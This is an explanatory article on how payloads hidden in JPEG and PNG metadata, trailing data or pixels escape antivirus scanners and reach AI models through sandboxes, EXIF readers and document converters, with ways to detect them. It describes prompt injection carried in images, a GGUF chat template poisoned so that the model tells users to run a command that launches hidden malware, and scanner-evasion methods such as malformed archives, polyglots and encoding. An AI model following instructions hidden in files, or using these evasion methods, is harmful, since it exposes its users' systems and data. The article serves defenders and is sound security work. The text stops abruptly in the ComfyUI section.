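# Why antivirus misses payloads hidden in images on generative AI platforms, and how they could be detected

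## Image files, virus scanners and AI platforms

An image file can carry data that image viewers do not display. Most of it is ordinary, such as the camera model and the time the photograph was taken. Some of it may be a payload, which is content that someone has hidden in the file. This could be a harmless test string, code, or an instruction meant for an AI model. Hiding data so that nobody notices it is called steganography, and attackers used it to smuggle malicious software past security products long before generative AI existed. AI platforms, the online services for using models such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new place where hidden data can be revealed, because they accept image uploads and some can also run code on the uploaded file.

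In *Infecting Generative AI With Viruses*, Noever and McKee (2025) took a JPEG image of a single white pixel and added the EICAR string after the image data. This string is a harmless 68-character text that antivirus products report by convention. Windows File Explorer and Microsoft Paint opened the file normally. On VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many antivirus products, 1 of 55 products flagged it. Noever and McKee then uploaded the image to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which described a one-pixel picture and did not mention the text. When asked, the model wrote code that separated the text from the picture on one of the platform's computers, and it offered both parts for download.

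The two researchers knew where the text was and told the model where to cut, so the platform did not find the payload itself. Nothing harmful ran. Their abstract places the text in the image's metadata, but the file they describe has it after the end of the picture. A check that looks in only one of those places would miss a payload in the other.

### How a JPEG file is laid out

A file is a sequence of bytes, and programmers usually write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the standard that defines JPEG, divides the sequence with markers. A marker is the byte FF followed by a second byte that gives its type. A typical JPEG photograph runs in this order:

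1. The start marker, FF D8.
2. A series of segments. Each has a marker, a two-byte length and then its content. Some hold tables that the decoder needs to rebuild the picture. Others hold comments (marker FF FE) or data that a particular program has added for its own use (markers FF E0 to FF EF).
3. A header with the width and height of the picture.
4. The compressed picture data, with a short header of its own.
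5. The end marker, FF D9.

Metadata are fields that describe the picture but are not part of it. In a JPEG they sit in the comment and application segments. Cameras write metadata in a format called EXIF, usually in a segment with the marker FF E1. According to *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2025), EXIF can record the maker and model of the camera, the software that processed the picture, the exposure settings, the GPS position and the time of capture. Zhong and colleagues train a detector of AI-generated images on these fields, so a platform that strips all metadata loses information that could help identify such images.

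A two-byte length field allows 65,533 bytes of content in one comment or application segment, enough for the EICAR string more than 900 times over, and CCITT set no limit on the number of segments. CCITT also left the meaning of these bytes to the program that reads them, so almost any content is valid there. Because different programs may define application segments differently, CCITT advised removing them when a file moves from one software environment to another. A platform that followed this advice would also delete a payload in an application segment, but not one in a comment.

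A decoder can stop reading at the end marker, FF D9. Bytes after it belong to no segment, and viewers ignore them. Noever and McKee put their test string in this trailing data. A program that searches for the first FF D9 may stop too early, because EXIF data often includes a small preview JPEG with its own end marker. To find the true end of the picture, the program has to step from segment to segment by the stated lengths. The compressed picture data cannot contain a false end marker, because the encoder writes 00 after every FF byte that belongs to the data.

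### How a PNG file is laid out

PNG files have a more regular structure. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) requires eight fixed opening bytes, 89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A, of which the second to fourth spell "PNG". The rest is a series of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, the data, and a four-byte check value that the encoder computes from the type and the data. The first chunk, IHDR, gives the size of the picture. IDAT chunks hold the compressed picture, and IEND marks the end.

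The first letter of the type determines how a decoder treats a chunk it does not recognise. If the letter is uppercase, the chunk is critical, and the decoder must warn the user that it cannot safely interpret the image. If the letter is lowercase, the chunk is ancillary, and the decoder can skip it and show the picture. This rule lets people extend the format without breaking old software, but it also means that viewers skip unfamiliar ancillary chunks without warning the user.

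Three ancillary chunk types hold text: tEXt, zTXt and iTXt. A file may contain any number of them, almost anywhere between the first and last chunks, and a single chunk can hold about two billion bytes of data. A zTXt chunk compresses its text, so the text is not readable in the file. A separate chunk, eXIf, carries camera data, and organisations may also define private chunk types. The check value is meant to catch damage in transmission. Whoever adds a chunk computes a matching value for it, so a correct value is not evidence that the content is harmless or that the original author put it there. Bytes after IEND are trailing data, as in a JPEG.

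### Text in the pixels themselves

Metadata and trailing data don't change the pixels, but steganography in the stricter sense alters the picture itself. Programs typically store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody can see the difference between a red of 200 and a red of 201, so small changes like this can encode a hidden message. *Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021), a survey of malware hidden in images, distinguishes methods that alter pixel values directly from methods that alter the frequency values that formats such as JPEG store instead of pixels.

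*Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, includes both methods and a PNG text chunk. It shows an original logo beside a version that carries a payload, and the two look identical to the eye. Capacity is rarely an obstacle. With one hidden bit in each colour value, the 68 characters of the EICAR string need 544 bits, or 182 pixels, which is fewer than a 14-by-14 icon contains. The single white pixel in Noever and McKee's test could have held three bits this way.

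Data hidden in pixel values is harder to find than data in a comment, because it has no fixed place in the file and no readable form. It can also be more fragile, since resizing the picture or saving it again as a JPEG changes the pixel values and may destroy the message. Saving it as a PNG keeps the message, because PNG compression loses no information.

### What a file scanner does

A file scanner is antivirus software that classifies a file by examining its bytes. The oldest method is to search for signatures, which are byte patterns that identify known malware. A signature often has conditions attached, such as that the pattern must appear at the start of the file or that the file must be a Windows program. (The PNG specification also calls the first eight bytes of an image a signature, but these are unrelated to malware.) Newer products add statistical methods that look for unusual structure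 or behaviour. Chaganti and colleagues found that existing products concentrate on executable files, the kind that a computer runs as programs, and have difficulty detecting malware in images and sound files. A file that passes a scan may still hold a payload, because passing means only that the scanner found no match and nothing unusual enough to report.

A scanner cannot flag every image that contains invisible data, because most such data is legitimate. Under Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, for example, images that Claude produces by running code on the Claude API leave the platform with a signed record of their origin in the metadata. The record adds a few kilobytes and leaves the visible picture unchanged. Chaganti and colleagues point out that blocking all images is hardly practical either, because businesses send and receive them all day.

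### Test strings, program code and instructions

What a hidden payload can do, and what a check has to recognise, depends on which of three things it is.

A test string does nothing, but antivirus makers have agreed to report it, so a tester can use it to check whether a scanner is running and whether it inspects the part of the file that contains the string. If the scanner misses the string, there is a gap in its inspection, but this does not show that real malware in the same place would have caused harm. Detecting the string also does not guarantee that the scanner would have recognised real malware.

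Code has to run before it can do damage. An image viewer draws pixels and does not execute the text in a comment, so an attacker needs a second program to extract the code and start it. Chaganti and colleagues give the example of LokiBot, malware whose operators hid code in a PNG file to get it past email security tools. They write that images usually serve as a stager, an early stage that prepares the rest of an attack. Attackers also build polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, such as an image and an archive. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) reports that attackers often choose an image as the outward format. Whether such a file does harm depends on which program opens it.

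An instruction works only if a model follows it. It may be an ordinary sentence, such as a request to forward a document, and does not have to run as code. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the material it is processing as a command from its user. The logo in *Agentic AI Defense*, which arrives in an email signature and carries text meant for an AI agent, is an example. The text has to reach the model in readable form, so an instruction that stays in a comment field has no effect. If the model follows the instruction, the damage depends on what the model has permission to do. Antivirus signatures are of little help because an attacker can word the same request in countless ways.

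### Where an upload goes

On an AI platform an uploaded image passes through several parts, and the file does not look the same in each of them.

A developer who uploads a file through Anthropic's *Files API* receives an identifier to use in any number of later requests. The file stays in storage until the developer deletes it or it expires. Anthropic stores uploads "as-is", so any metadata or trailing data remain in the file. The developer can then send the file to the model as an image or to a computer where the model runs code.

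Preprocessing converts an image file into a form the model can take in. OpenAI resizes images before analysis, and according to its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, the model does not process file names or metadata. Anthropic also scales down large images; the limit in its late 2025 guide was 1,568 pixels on the long edge.

The model receives the result. It can read words visible in the picture, as OpenAI's *Images and vision* notes for its own models, but a comment field or trailing data is not part of that picture. When GPT-4o described only a single pixel, it probably accurately described everything it had received.

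The sandbox is an isolated, temporary computer in which the platform runs code for the user. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes it as a "fully sandboxed virtual machine" and states that any file in the model's input goes there automatically. Code in the sandbox can read individual pixels or open the file as plain bytes, which is how the text came out of the white pixel. OpenAI discards the data after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's sandbox has no internet access, but a developer can return to the same one for up to 30 days, so an extracted file may still be there weeks later. Isolation limits the damage malicious code can do, but the code's output can still go back to the model as text or leave the platform as a download.

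Developers can also connect the model to tools outside the sandbox, such as a mailbox, a database or a command line on the user's own machine. The model can pass one tool's output to another, so an instruction that enters through an image can influence an action in another system.

A defender's chance of detecting a hidden payload depends on which of these points is checked. In storage, a scanner can read every byte of the file, but the payload may be encoded in a form that matches no signature. Preprocessing opens the file but needs to examine only the picture. In the sandbox, a program may decode hidden or encoded bytes into readable text or a new file, which a scanner could then examine. By the time a tool is about to act, the text may be readable but carry no trace of the image it came from.

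## Why file scanners pass text hidden in images

In Noever and McKee's test, 54 of 55 antivirus products passed an image file with the EICAR string added after the picture in plain text. This is understandable because scanners have to check many files quickly with few false alarms, and text in a picture does nothing until another program extracts it.

### The steps of a scan

Most commercial scanners are closed-source, but ClamAV, which Cisco maintains, is open-source and has a public manual. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) tested ClamAV and 35 other products and described the steps scanners generally follow. A scanner identifies the file's type, selects the signatures for that type, determines which parts of the file to examine, and compares those parts with the signatures.

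ClamAV identifies a file's type mostly by comparing its first bytes with a list of known formats. It does not use the file name, and all the scanners in Jana and Shmatikov's test ignored the extension. A JPEG with a string in a comment or after its end marker still begins with FF D8, so the scanner correctly classifies it as a JPEG, but then treats the text as part of an image.

The file type determines which signatures the scanner tries. ClamAV's *Extended signature format* describes signatures that each have a name, the type of file they apply to, a position, and the bytes to match. A signature for plain text files does not run on a JPEG, even when the JPEG contains the text it matches. Developers can write a signature that applies to every file, but ClamAV's manual calls this "not ideal" because the scanner then has to run it on every file.

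A signature's pattern can be set to match anywhere in the file, or only at a fixed distance from the start or end. A signature that requires the pattern at the start cannot match it if it comes after a picture. Jana and Shmatikov found that ClamAV missed the EICAR string in the middle of an archive because it searched for the string only at the start. Signatures can also require a certain file size or container type. ClamAV warns developers that one container setting prevents the alert when the malicious file is inside an archive.

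Next, the scanner prepares the file. ClamAV converts plain text to lowercase and decodes certain encodings in JavaScript, so that small variations do not defeat a signature. It treats images differently. Its JPEG parser, first written by Kojm (2011), steps through the segments at the front of the file and, according to a later comment in the code, "stops when it reaches the image data", so it never reaches trailing data.

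According to the manual for *clamd.conf*, ClamAV's settings file, the scanner still checks the original file when image processing is off, so a signature that applies to any file and any position could match a string after the picture. ClamAV also searches files for embedded programs and archives and scans those separately. Short text is harder to pick out because text formats have no fixed opening bytes. *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026) reports that signature-based tools still perform relatively poorly on text files.

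By default, ClamAV skips files over 100 MB and stops scanning after 400 MB of data, 17 levels of nesting or two minutes. Without such limits, an attacker could disable the scanner. *Recursive stack overflow in jpeg parsing code* (Kitterman) describes an old ClamAV bug of this kind, in which the scanner followed preview images inside preview images until it ran out of stack memory. In November 2026, ClamAV added limits to stop crafted archives from filling the scanner's temporary storage (ClamAV, 2026).

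Attackers also exploit file-size limits. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware that criminals advertise on YouTube, found programs that their makers had inflated beyond the upload limits of services such as VirusTotal. Noever and McKee's one-pixel image was far below any limit, so size cannot explain its result.

If nothing matches, the scanner reports no threat. ClamAV's alert for files that exceed a limit is off by default, so a user cannot tell from a clean result whether the scanner examined the whole file.

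### Encoded text

A signature describes particular bytes. Compressing a payload or encoding it in Base64, which represents any data with 64 ordinary characters, changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. A program can still decode the payload and recover the same content. Text in a PNG's zTXt chunk can escape signatures in the same way because it is stored compressed.

Scanners undo the encodings their developers expect, where they expect them. For example, ClamAV unpacks archives and decodes strings in JavaScript. Trying every possible decoding on every field of every image would take far too long, and an attacker could add another layer of encoding.

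Statistical methods can flag a suspicious file without knowing the payload in advance, for example by spotting EXIF fields that look like random data. Chaganti and colleagues judged in 2021 that these methods were not accurate enough for everyday use in companies. They also found too few known samples of malware in media files to train machine-learning detectors well. Few companies have specialists who can examine the many images that pass through their networks.

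### Different programs read the same bytes differently

A scanner can also miss a payload because it interprets the file differently from the program that later opens it. In 2004, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned in *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* that a false size in an archive's header could lead a scanner to pass its contents. In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov developed a general explanation of such cases and extended it from archives to programs and office documents.

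They divided the errors into two classes. In the first, the scanner misidentifies the file type, so it applies the wrong signatures or does not unpack the contents. In the second, it identifies the type correctly but misreads the structure. They tested the scanners with five simple viruses, including the EICAR string, all of which the scanners recognised in an unmodified file. They then changed only the structural information around the virus, and counted a miss only if an ordinary program could still open the file.

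"Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit" describes 45 ways to evade antivirus scanners, either by disguising a file's type or by exploiting differences between how the scanner and the target program read the file. All 36 scanners tested were vulnerable to both classes of attack. A false length in one archive header made 35 scanners miss the EICAR test string, although the standard Linux unpacking program still extracted it after printing a warning. Some tests used an image format as a disguise. Adding the bytes that identify a JPEG to an infected Windows program made 5 scanners miss the virus, and doing the same to an infected Linux program made 10 miss it.

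Jana and Shmatikov argued that writing a better parser would not solve the problem. If a file follows the specification of its format exactly, every program that opens it should extract the same content. Real programs also accept many damaged or irregular files, and each handles them in its own way. To be certain, a scanner would have to examine what every program that might open the file would extract, including results caused by bugs, and its developers would have to update it whenever any of those programs changed. Even developers who try to copy another program's behaviour find it hard. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from file processing.

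More recently, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) described the same problem in Gmail, which uses a machine-learning model called Magika to identify some attachments and send them to the right scanner. The researchers changed a few bytes of a malicious PDF and removed its extension. Gmail sent the file to the wrong scanner and let it through, but a normal PDF viewer on Linux could still open it. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not recognise, so the test measured the routing and not the signatures.

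Image software has the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-40930* (2026) describes a bug in one version of libpng, the reference library for PNG files. When the library discarded certain chunks of an animated image, it skipped the header but not the data after it, so it could read that data as a new chunk. A correct parser would skip the data too.

On an AI platform, there is no fixed list of programs that might process a file, because the model can write new ones. In Noever and McKee's test, GPT-4o wrote the program that extracted the text only after the upload, so no scanner developer could have copied that program's behaviour in advance.

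### What the polyglot study measured

Polyglot files are the extreme case, because two programs can each read the same file correctly and get different results. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied how attackers use these files and how well existing tools detect them. A later version, *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*, appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2025, and its abstract lists generative AI interfaces among the systems at risk.

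Between November 2022 and January 2023, the team searched public security reports and threat feeds and obtained samples from two malware databases. They found 15 attacks that used polyglot files, and 30 distinct files. They excluded files with hidden content that only another part of the same malware could read, which ruled out many encrypted payloads in pictures. The survey therefore understates how often attackers hide payloads in images, and it does not cover plain text in a comment field.

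Since 30 files are too few to test a detector, Koch and colleagues wrote a program that combines harmless files in the same ways the attackers had. Their test set contained 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files. They compared five existing tools that identify file formats or search for embedded files with PolyConv, a neural network they trained. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines recall (the share of polyglots that a tool flags) and precision (the share of flagged files that are polyglots).

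| Method | Task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing tool | Is the file a polyglot? | 93.32% |
| Pattern rules for images | Does the image contain extra content? | 90.15% |
| PolyConv | Is the file a polyglot? | 99.20% |
| Best existing tool | Which formats does the file contain? | 83.74% |
| PolyConv | Which formats does the file contain? | 99.47% |

The existing tools failed mostly by missing polyglots. Several of them also label PowerShell and JavaScript, which attackers often use, simply as text. The pattern rules for images had a recall of 82.08%, so they missed about 18% of polyglots. Their recall and F1 score together imply a precision close to 100%, so they rarely raised false alarms.

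About 96% of the test files were polyglots, so a program that flagged every file would score an F1 of 97.7%, higher than any of the existing tools. PolyConv's 99.20% is better, but that score is consistent with anything from no false alarms to false alarms on about a third of the ordinary files. Koch and colleagues also report an almost perfect precision-recall curve, so the true rate is probably much nearer the low end. A platform where nearly every upload is an ordinary picture would still have to measure false alarms on its own traffic. PolyConv was trained only on harmless files, so it detects that a file has two formats, not whether it is malicious. It may also miss a second format that lies beyond the amount of data it can read.

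The study also cites an earlier test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious files that were both a JPEG and a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect that the products identified the files as JPEGs and never examined the Java part, though they could not prove it. That test dates from 2020, so it is weak evidence about products on sale now. Later measurements, such as the 2025 Gmail test, confirm that type identification can still fail, but they used other formats.

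### The cost of false alarms

A scanner that flagged all unexpected data or irregular structure in images would raise too many false alarms. Even a rule that wrongly flagged one clean image in a thousand would produce 10,000 false alarms for every ten million clean uploads, and staff who receive that many alerts soon stop reading them.

In 2020, ClamAV's developers tried a mild version of such a check by adding an alert for images that break the rules of their format. According to the change notes for Kojm's parser, bugs in the PNG parser had caused so many errors around that time that the developers switched off PNG recognition through an update. They also stopped counting a missing final byte in GIF files as a fault, because it turned out to be fairly common. The alert has remained off by default. It would miss most hidden text anyway, because a JPEG with a long comment breaks no rule.

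Program files, like images, often depart from their format's specification. Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows program files in circulation do so in some way. A scanner that blocked every irregular file would be unusable.

### Text that no program extracts

Text in a comment field is inert, which is also a good reason to let such files pass. Whether a scanner should flag it depends on how likely a program is to extract it, and the scanner usually has no information about that.

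The security industry argued over this point in March 2026, after a researcher named Aziz published a way to build Zombie ZIP, a malformed ZIP file that scanners did not unpack. SC Media reported that only 1 of 51 products on VirusTotal detected the malware inside. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reported that about 60 of 63 missed it. But ordinary archive programs could not open the file either, so an attacker would first need to get a special extraction program onto the victim's computer. CERT/CC published a warning on 9 March, then replaced it on 24 March with *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), which concluded that the behaviour did not meet the criteria for a vulnerability.

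This reasoning holds up well for a home computer. It is weaker for an AI platform with a sandbox, where anyone can get a program that extracts the payload by asking the model to write one.

### Attacks that used images

In the documented attacks the picture was one of several parts, and a separate program extracted the payload each time.

Koch and colleagues describe attacks in 2021 by Lazarus, a hacking group that operates from North Korea. The victim received a Word document by email. A macro, a small program inside the document, saved a PNG image and converted it to BMP, a format that usually stores pictures without compression. The conversion decompressed a script that the attackers had placed after the BMP's picture data. The macro then opened the BMP with MSHTA, a Windows program that runs scripts. The script was compressed while the file was a PNG, so a signature for the script's text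 could not have matched.

Cisco Umbrella, a security service, investigated a JPEG that had a command hidden in its metadata. A customer had received an email with a link to the file. The fields for the camera's make and model contained the command, which was written in PHP, a language that many web servers run, and partly encoded in Base64. Software that searches the pixels for hidden data found nothing. One online sandbox also found nothing, but a second one with different settings identified the file as malware. A short PHP script on a hacked website probably read the two fields and executed their contents, but the site went offline before the investigators could recover the script.

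The third case concerns online shops that run on the e-commerce system Magento. According to the security site rfxn, attackers uploaded files that began like GIF images and contained PHP code. The victim's machine already had the program needed to run the code, which was the shop's own web server. One attacker's initial files were only 377 to 409 bytes long. Attackers used these initial files to install much larger backdoors, which were ordinary PHP files not disguised as images.

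The first two attacks depended on an extraction program that the attackers supplied, and the third on a server that ran uploaded files. A scanner that examined only the image would have had only part of the evidence. In the Lazarus case, the macro in the Word document was probably easier to detect.

### Malicious model files in November 2026

AI model files can also carry trailing data. People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files. These start with a header and a table listing the position of each block of the model's numerical weights, followed by the blocks. Programs that load the model read only the listed blocks and ignore any bytes after the last one, much as an image viewer ignores bytes after the end marker.

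Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims is probably lower than the title implies, because the site counts downloads, not people. In the largest campaign, the attackers placed a program for controlling Windows computers remotely after the last block of two models. They compressed it in one of them, which removed the patterns that a scanner could recognise.

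The models worked normally, and the hidden program stayed inert at first. Later the attackers changed the chat template, the part of the file that formats each conversation for the model. The new template included an instruction for the model to begin its answers with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would extract and start the hidden program. Extraction therefore depended on the user trusting the model's output. A payload in an image on an AI platform can reach a user in a similar way if a model extracts it and offers it as a download.

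A file format can rule out trailing data. The loader for Safetensors, another common model format, rejects a file if the listed blocks do not fill it exactly. JPEG and PNG viewers do not make this check. Düzgün warns that tools which inspect only the last few kilobytes of a GGUF file can miss the payload, so a reliable check has to start where the model data ends.

### Behaviour and reputation

Antivirus companies can reply that a file scan is only one layer of protection. Their products also monitor what programs do while they run and check the reputation of a file or the website it came from. If a hidden program is extracted and starts to steal passwords, the product may stop it then. On this view, a miss on VirusTotal is weak evidence that a customer is unprotected.

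There is good evidence that other defenses can catch some payloads that a file scan misses. According to Jana and Shmatikov, VirusTotal runs the command-line versions of antivirus products, which do not monitor files in use. In their own tests, ClamAV detected a virus once a user had unpacked it from a malformed archive into a monitored folder, because it was then an ordinary file again. Reputation checks can also help. Cisco Umbrella could block the website that hosted the suspicious JPEG without information about how the payload worked.

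Both layers can miss malware. ClamAV missed a virus in a malformed Word document even when the user opened it, because the program that opened the document never wrote the extracted code to disk as a separate file. *From Cracks to Crooks* found malware that stays inactive when it detects an analysis environment. Cisco Umbrella suggests that the first sandbox found nothing because the command in the JPEG looked like a harmless search-and-replace function and did nothing without further input from the attacker.

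On an AI platform, these layers also operate in different places. Antivirus software on the user's computer cannot observe code in the platform's sandbox decoding a payload, and can act only if the user downloads the result. When a user uploads an image directly, the platform has no source website whose reputation it could check. If the payload is an instruction to the model, there may be no malicious program for these layers to detect.

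## How text hidden in an image reaches a model

When a model describes a photograph, the platform normally passes it only the picture, without the comments or camera data in the file. This is the pixel route. Text hidden in the file can still reach the model by the file route, in which another program opens the original file and passes on what it finds.

Anthropic's *Vision* states that Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata from images passed to it". OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT users says its models do not read metadata either, and OpenAI tells developers the same. Neither company mentions trailing data in these documents, but the step that removes metadata should remove it too.

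Google makes no comparable statement in its guides to Gemini. Google's *Image understanding*, for developers, covers formats, sizes and costs. Google Cloud's *Image understanding*, for business customers, lists the models' limitations without mentioning metadata. Both advise users to check that images are the right way up. Phones often save photos sideways and record the correct orientation in an EXIF field, so the advice would make sense if Gemini ignored that field. This is weak evidence, and developers who depend on the answer should test it.

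### The pixel route

The route has four steps: decoding, resizing, division into patches, and encoding.

A decoder rebuilds the picture as a grid of pixels with three colour values each, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes three million numbers. The grid has no place for metadata, such as comments and text chunks, or for bytes after the end marker, so they are lost at this step. Metadata such as an orientation field or a colour profile may still rotate the picture or shift its colours, but neither can add text to it.

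Decoding can also drop whole frames. Claude accepts GIF files but uses only the first frame of an animation, so text only in later frames does not reach it this way. OpenAI accepts GIFs only if they are not animated.

The platform then shrinks pictures that exceed the model's limits. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, while older ones accept up to 1,568. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. Because newer models need less shrinking, a message hidden in small colour changes is now more likely to survive this step. Shrinking can also reveal text that was not visible in the original, which matters mainly for instructions aimed at a model.

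Next, the platform divides the picture into square patches, which measure 28 by 28 pixels for Claude and 32 by 32 for OpenAI's recent models. One Claude patch covers 784 pixels, or 2,352 colour values. A neural network called an encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers that the model processes together with the user's text. Encoders learn mainly from what is visible in pictures, so they can represent a face or a printed word but are unlikely to turn a message in the lowest bits of the colour values into text.

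Words visible in the picture reach the model if they are legible. OpenAI recommends enlarging small text. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read and that Claude may make mistakes with images under 200 pixels.

Image pricing is consistent with this account. Companies bill by the token, the unit in which a model processes its input. For Claude, the number of tokens is the image's width divided by 28, rounded up, times its height divided by 28, rounded up. A 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens, whether or not the file contains a long comment. Cerebras, a company that hosts openly available models, likewise bases token use on the dimensions of the processed image and not on file size alone (*Image inputs*).

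OpenAI's rates for GPT-4o give the same result for Noever and McKee's one-pixel image, which would use 255 tokens (85 plus 170 for a single tile) whether or not the EICAR string follows the picture. A developer can run a similar check on any platform that reports token counts by sending the same picture with and without a long comment. A higher count for the file with the comment would suggest that the comment had reached the model.

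### The file route

On Anthropic's API, a developer chooses the route for each file and can send the same file by both routes. OpenAI's platform automatically copies any file in the model's input to the sandbox, so a single upload may take both without the developer choosing this.

From the sandbox, hidden text takes a few more steps to reach the model:

1. The model writes a program or a command that opens the file.
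2. The platform runs it.
3. The program prints some of what it has read.
4. The platform returns the printed output to the model as text.

Claude receives everything a command prints in Anthropic's sandbox, and it can also open text files directly. The sandbox includes unzip, unrar and 7zip, so Claude could unpack an archive that someone had joined to an image. The billing rules in Google's *Code execution* show that a program's output goes back into the model, because Google charges for it as input to the model's next step.

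The third step matters most for a defender. If a user asks when and where a photo was taken, the model may write a short program that prints all the EXIF fields, because they include the date and GPS position. If another field holds hidden text, the model receives that too, even though the user asked a harmless question and didn't know the text was there.

Models also run code on images without an explicit request. According to Google, when Gemini 3 Flash detects a detail too small to read, it writes code to crop and enlarge that part of the picture. OpenAI lists cropping, zooming, rotating and reading individual pixels among the uses of its own tool. Cropping alone does not expose metadata, because the program outputs a new picture and would not normally print the metadata fields. A program that reads pixel values could rebuild a message hidden in them, but the model would first have to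 know or guess how the sender encoded it.

### Whether the sandbox receives the original file

The file route reliably exposes metadata and trailing data only if the sandbox holds the original bytes. If a platform decoded the image and saved a new copy for the sandbox, trailing data would be lost, and metadata would survive only if the program saving the copy included it. None of the three companies makes clear in its code tool guides whether the sandbox receives the original file.

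The evidence that uploaded files reach the sandbox unchanged is strongest for Anthropic. It stores uploads unchanged, and a developer passes the stored file to the sandbox by its identifier. The copy in the sandbox is probably identical to the original, but Anthropic does not promise this in its guide to code execution.

OpenAI's guide does not specify whether images arrive in the sandbox unchanged, or whether "any files in the model input" includes images sent as a web address or as encoded data within the request. In *Huge escalation in input tokens when using code_interpreter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor recommends attaching images to the sandbox directly by their file identifier. This is weak evidence that the automatic copy does not always work as developers expect. In Noever and McKee's test, trailing data was still in the image when it reached the sandbox.

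According to Google's guide, developers can send a file within the request or upload it beforehand. The guide lists Pillow, a common image library that can read EXIF fields, among the installed libraries. It does not specify whether code receives the original image or a processed copy.

A defender can test whether a platform's sandbox receives the original image file by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. The defender computes the hash of a harmless image before uploading it, then asks the model to compute the hash of the copy in the sandbox. If the two match, the sandbox has the original file. The result applies only to that product and upload method, and the company may change either without notice.

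### Image readers and document converters

Some programs extract metadata from images by design and convert it into text for a model. Many companies use them to make their documents searchable. Because a language model works with text, a retrieval system first uses a reader to turn each file into text. It then splits the text into passages and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, the system adds the passages that best match it to the model's input.

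The image reader in RactoGateway, a Python library for applications built on language models, shows how this works. It opens the image with Pillow and writes a short text document, which has this form for a JPEG photo:

```
Image: office.jpg
Format: JPEG
Size: 4000x3000 pixels
Color mode: RGB
EXIF metadata:
  ImageDescription: (up to 200 characters)
  Make: (up to 200 characters)
  Model: (up to 200 characters)
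```

The reader stores the image's file name and EXIF text in the index, and anyone who edits the file can change both. It does not store the pixels, so the index has no description of what the photo shows, and a developer who wants a model to look at the picture has to send it separately. The reader puts the file name in the first line of the stored text, whereas OpenAI's models do not process the file name when they receive the image as pixels.

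The EXIF reader skips fields that contain raw bytes and cuts every other value to 200 characters. These limits do little to stop hidden text, because 200 characters are enough for the EICAR string or an instruction to a model. The reader would have copied up to 200 characters from each of the two camera fields that held the command in the JPEG that Cisco Umbrella investigated. The command would not have run, but a model could later have received it.

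The reader collects only EXIF data, so the document does not include ordinary PNG text chunks, JPEG comments or trailing data. EXIF extraction is on by default, and a developer can turn it off with one setting.

Hidden text may also stay in an index for months, taking effect only when someone asks a question that matches it. That person may never have seen the image. By then the text is stored as an ordinary passage, and the image file may no longer exist.

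MarkItDown, Microsoft's open-source program for converting files to the simple text format Markdown, combines the two routes. According to MarkItDown's *LLM integration*, it first extracts metadata from a JPEG or PNG with a separate program, ExifTool, if the user has installed it. If the user has connected a model, MarkItDown then sends it the picture, asks for a detailed caption, and adds the caption to the converted text. The output can therefore contain both the hidden metadata and a description of the visible picture.

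Other developers have built MarkItDown into tools for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.loaders.markitdown* shows an agent framework that uses MarkItDown to load images with their EXIF data. ToolUniverse, a tool collection from a Harvard laboratory, lets agents use MarkItDown on web addresses as well as local files, so an agent could convert a picture that a stranger has published. Real Python's *Python MarkItDown* explains how to connect MarkItDown to chat programs such as Claude Desktop. In all of these cases, Claude or another model receives the metadata as text from a tool and does not read it from the image itself, as the companies state.

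### What survives on each route

The table shows whether hidden or visible text can reach a model from each of four places in an image. The middle column applies when the sandbox holds the original file, and the last column describes a reader like RactoGateway's.

| Where the text is | Pixel route | Code in a sandbox | EXIF reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | No, lost in decoding | Yes, if a program prints it | EXIF text fields only |
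| Trailing data | No, lost in decoding | Yes, if a program prints it | No |
| Pixel values | May survive if the platform does not resize the picture, but the model is unlikely to read it | Yes, if a program knows the encoding | No |
| Visible text | Yes, if legible | Yes, if a program recognises the letters or the model views the picture | No |

If a platform offers only image descriptions, with no code tool or metadata reader, text in an image's metadata or trailing data does not reach the model. The platform still stores the file and may pass it to someone else who extracts the text.

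### Image generators that store their settings in metadata

ComfyUI is a popular open-source program for generating images. Users build a workflow by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a canvas. When ComfyUI saves an image as a PNG, it stores the workflow in the file's metadata as two text chunks, one recording the steps that ran and the other recording the whole canvas. Anyone who has the file can load it into ComfyUI and get the original workflow back.

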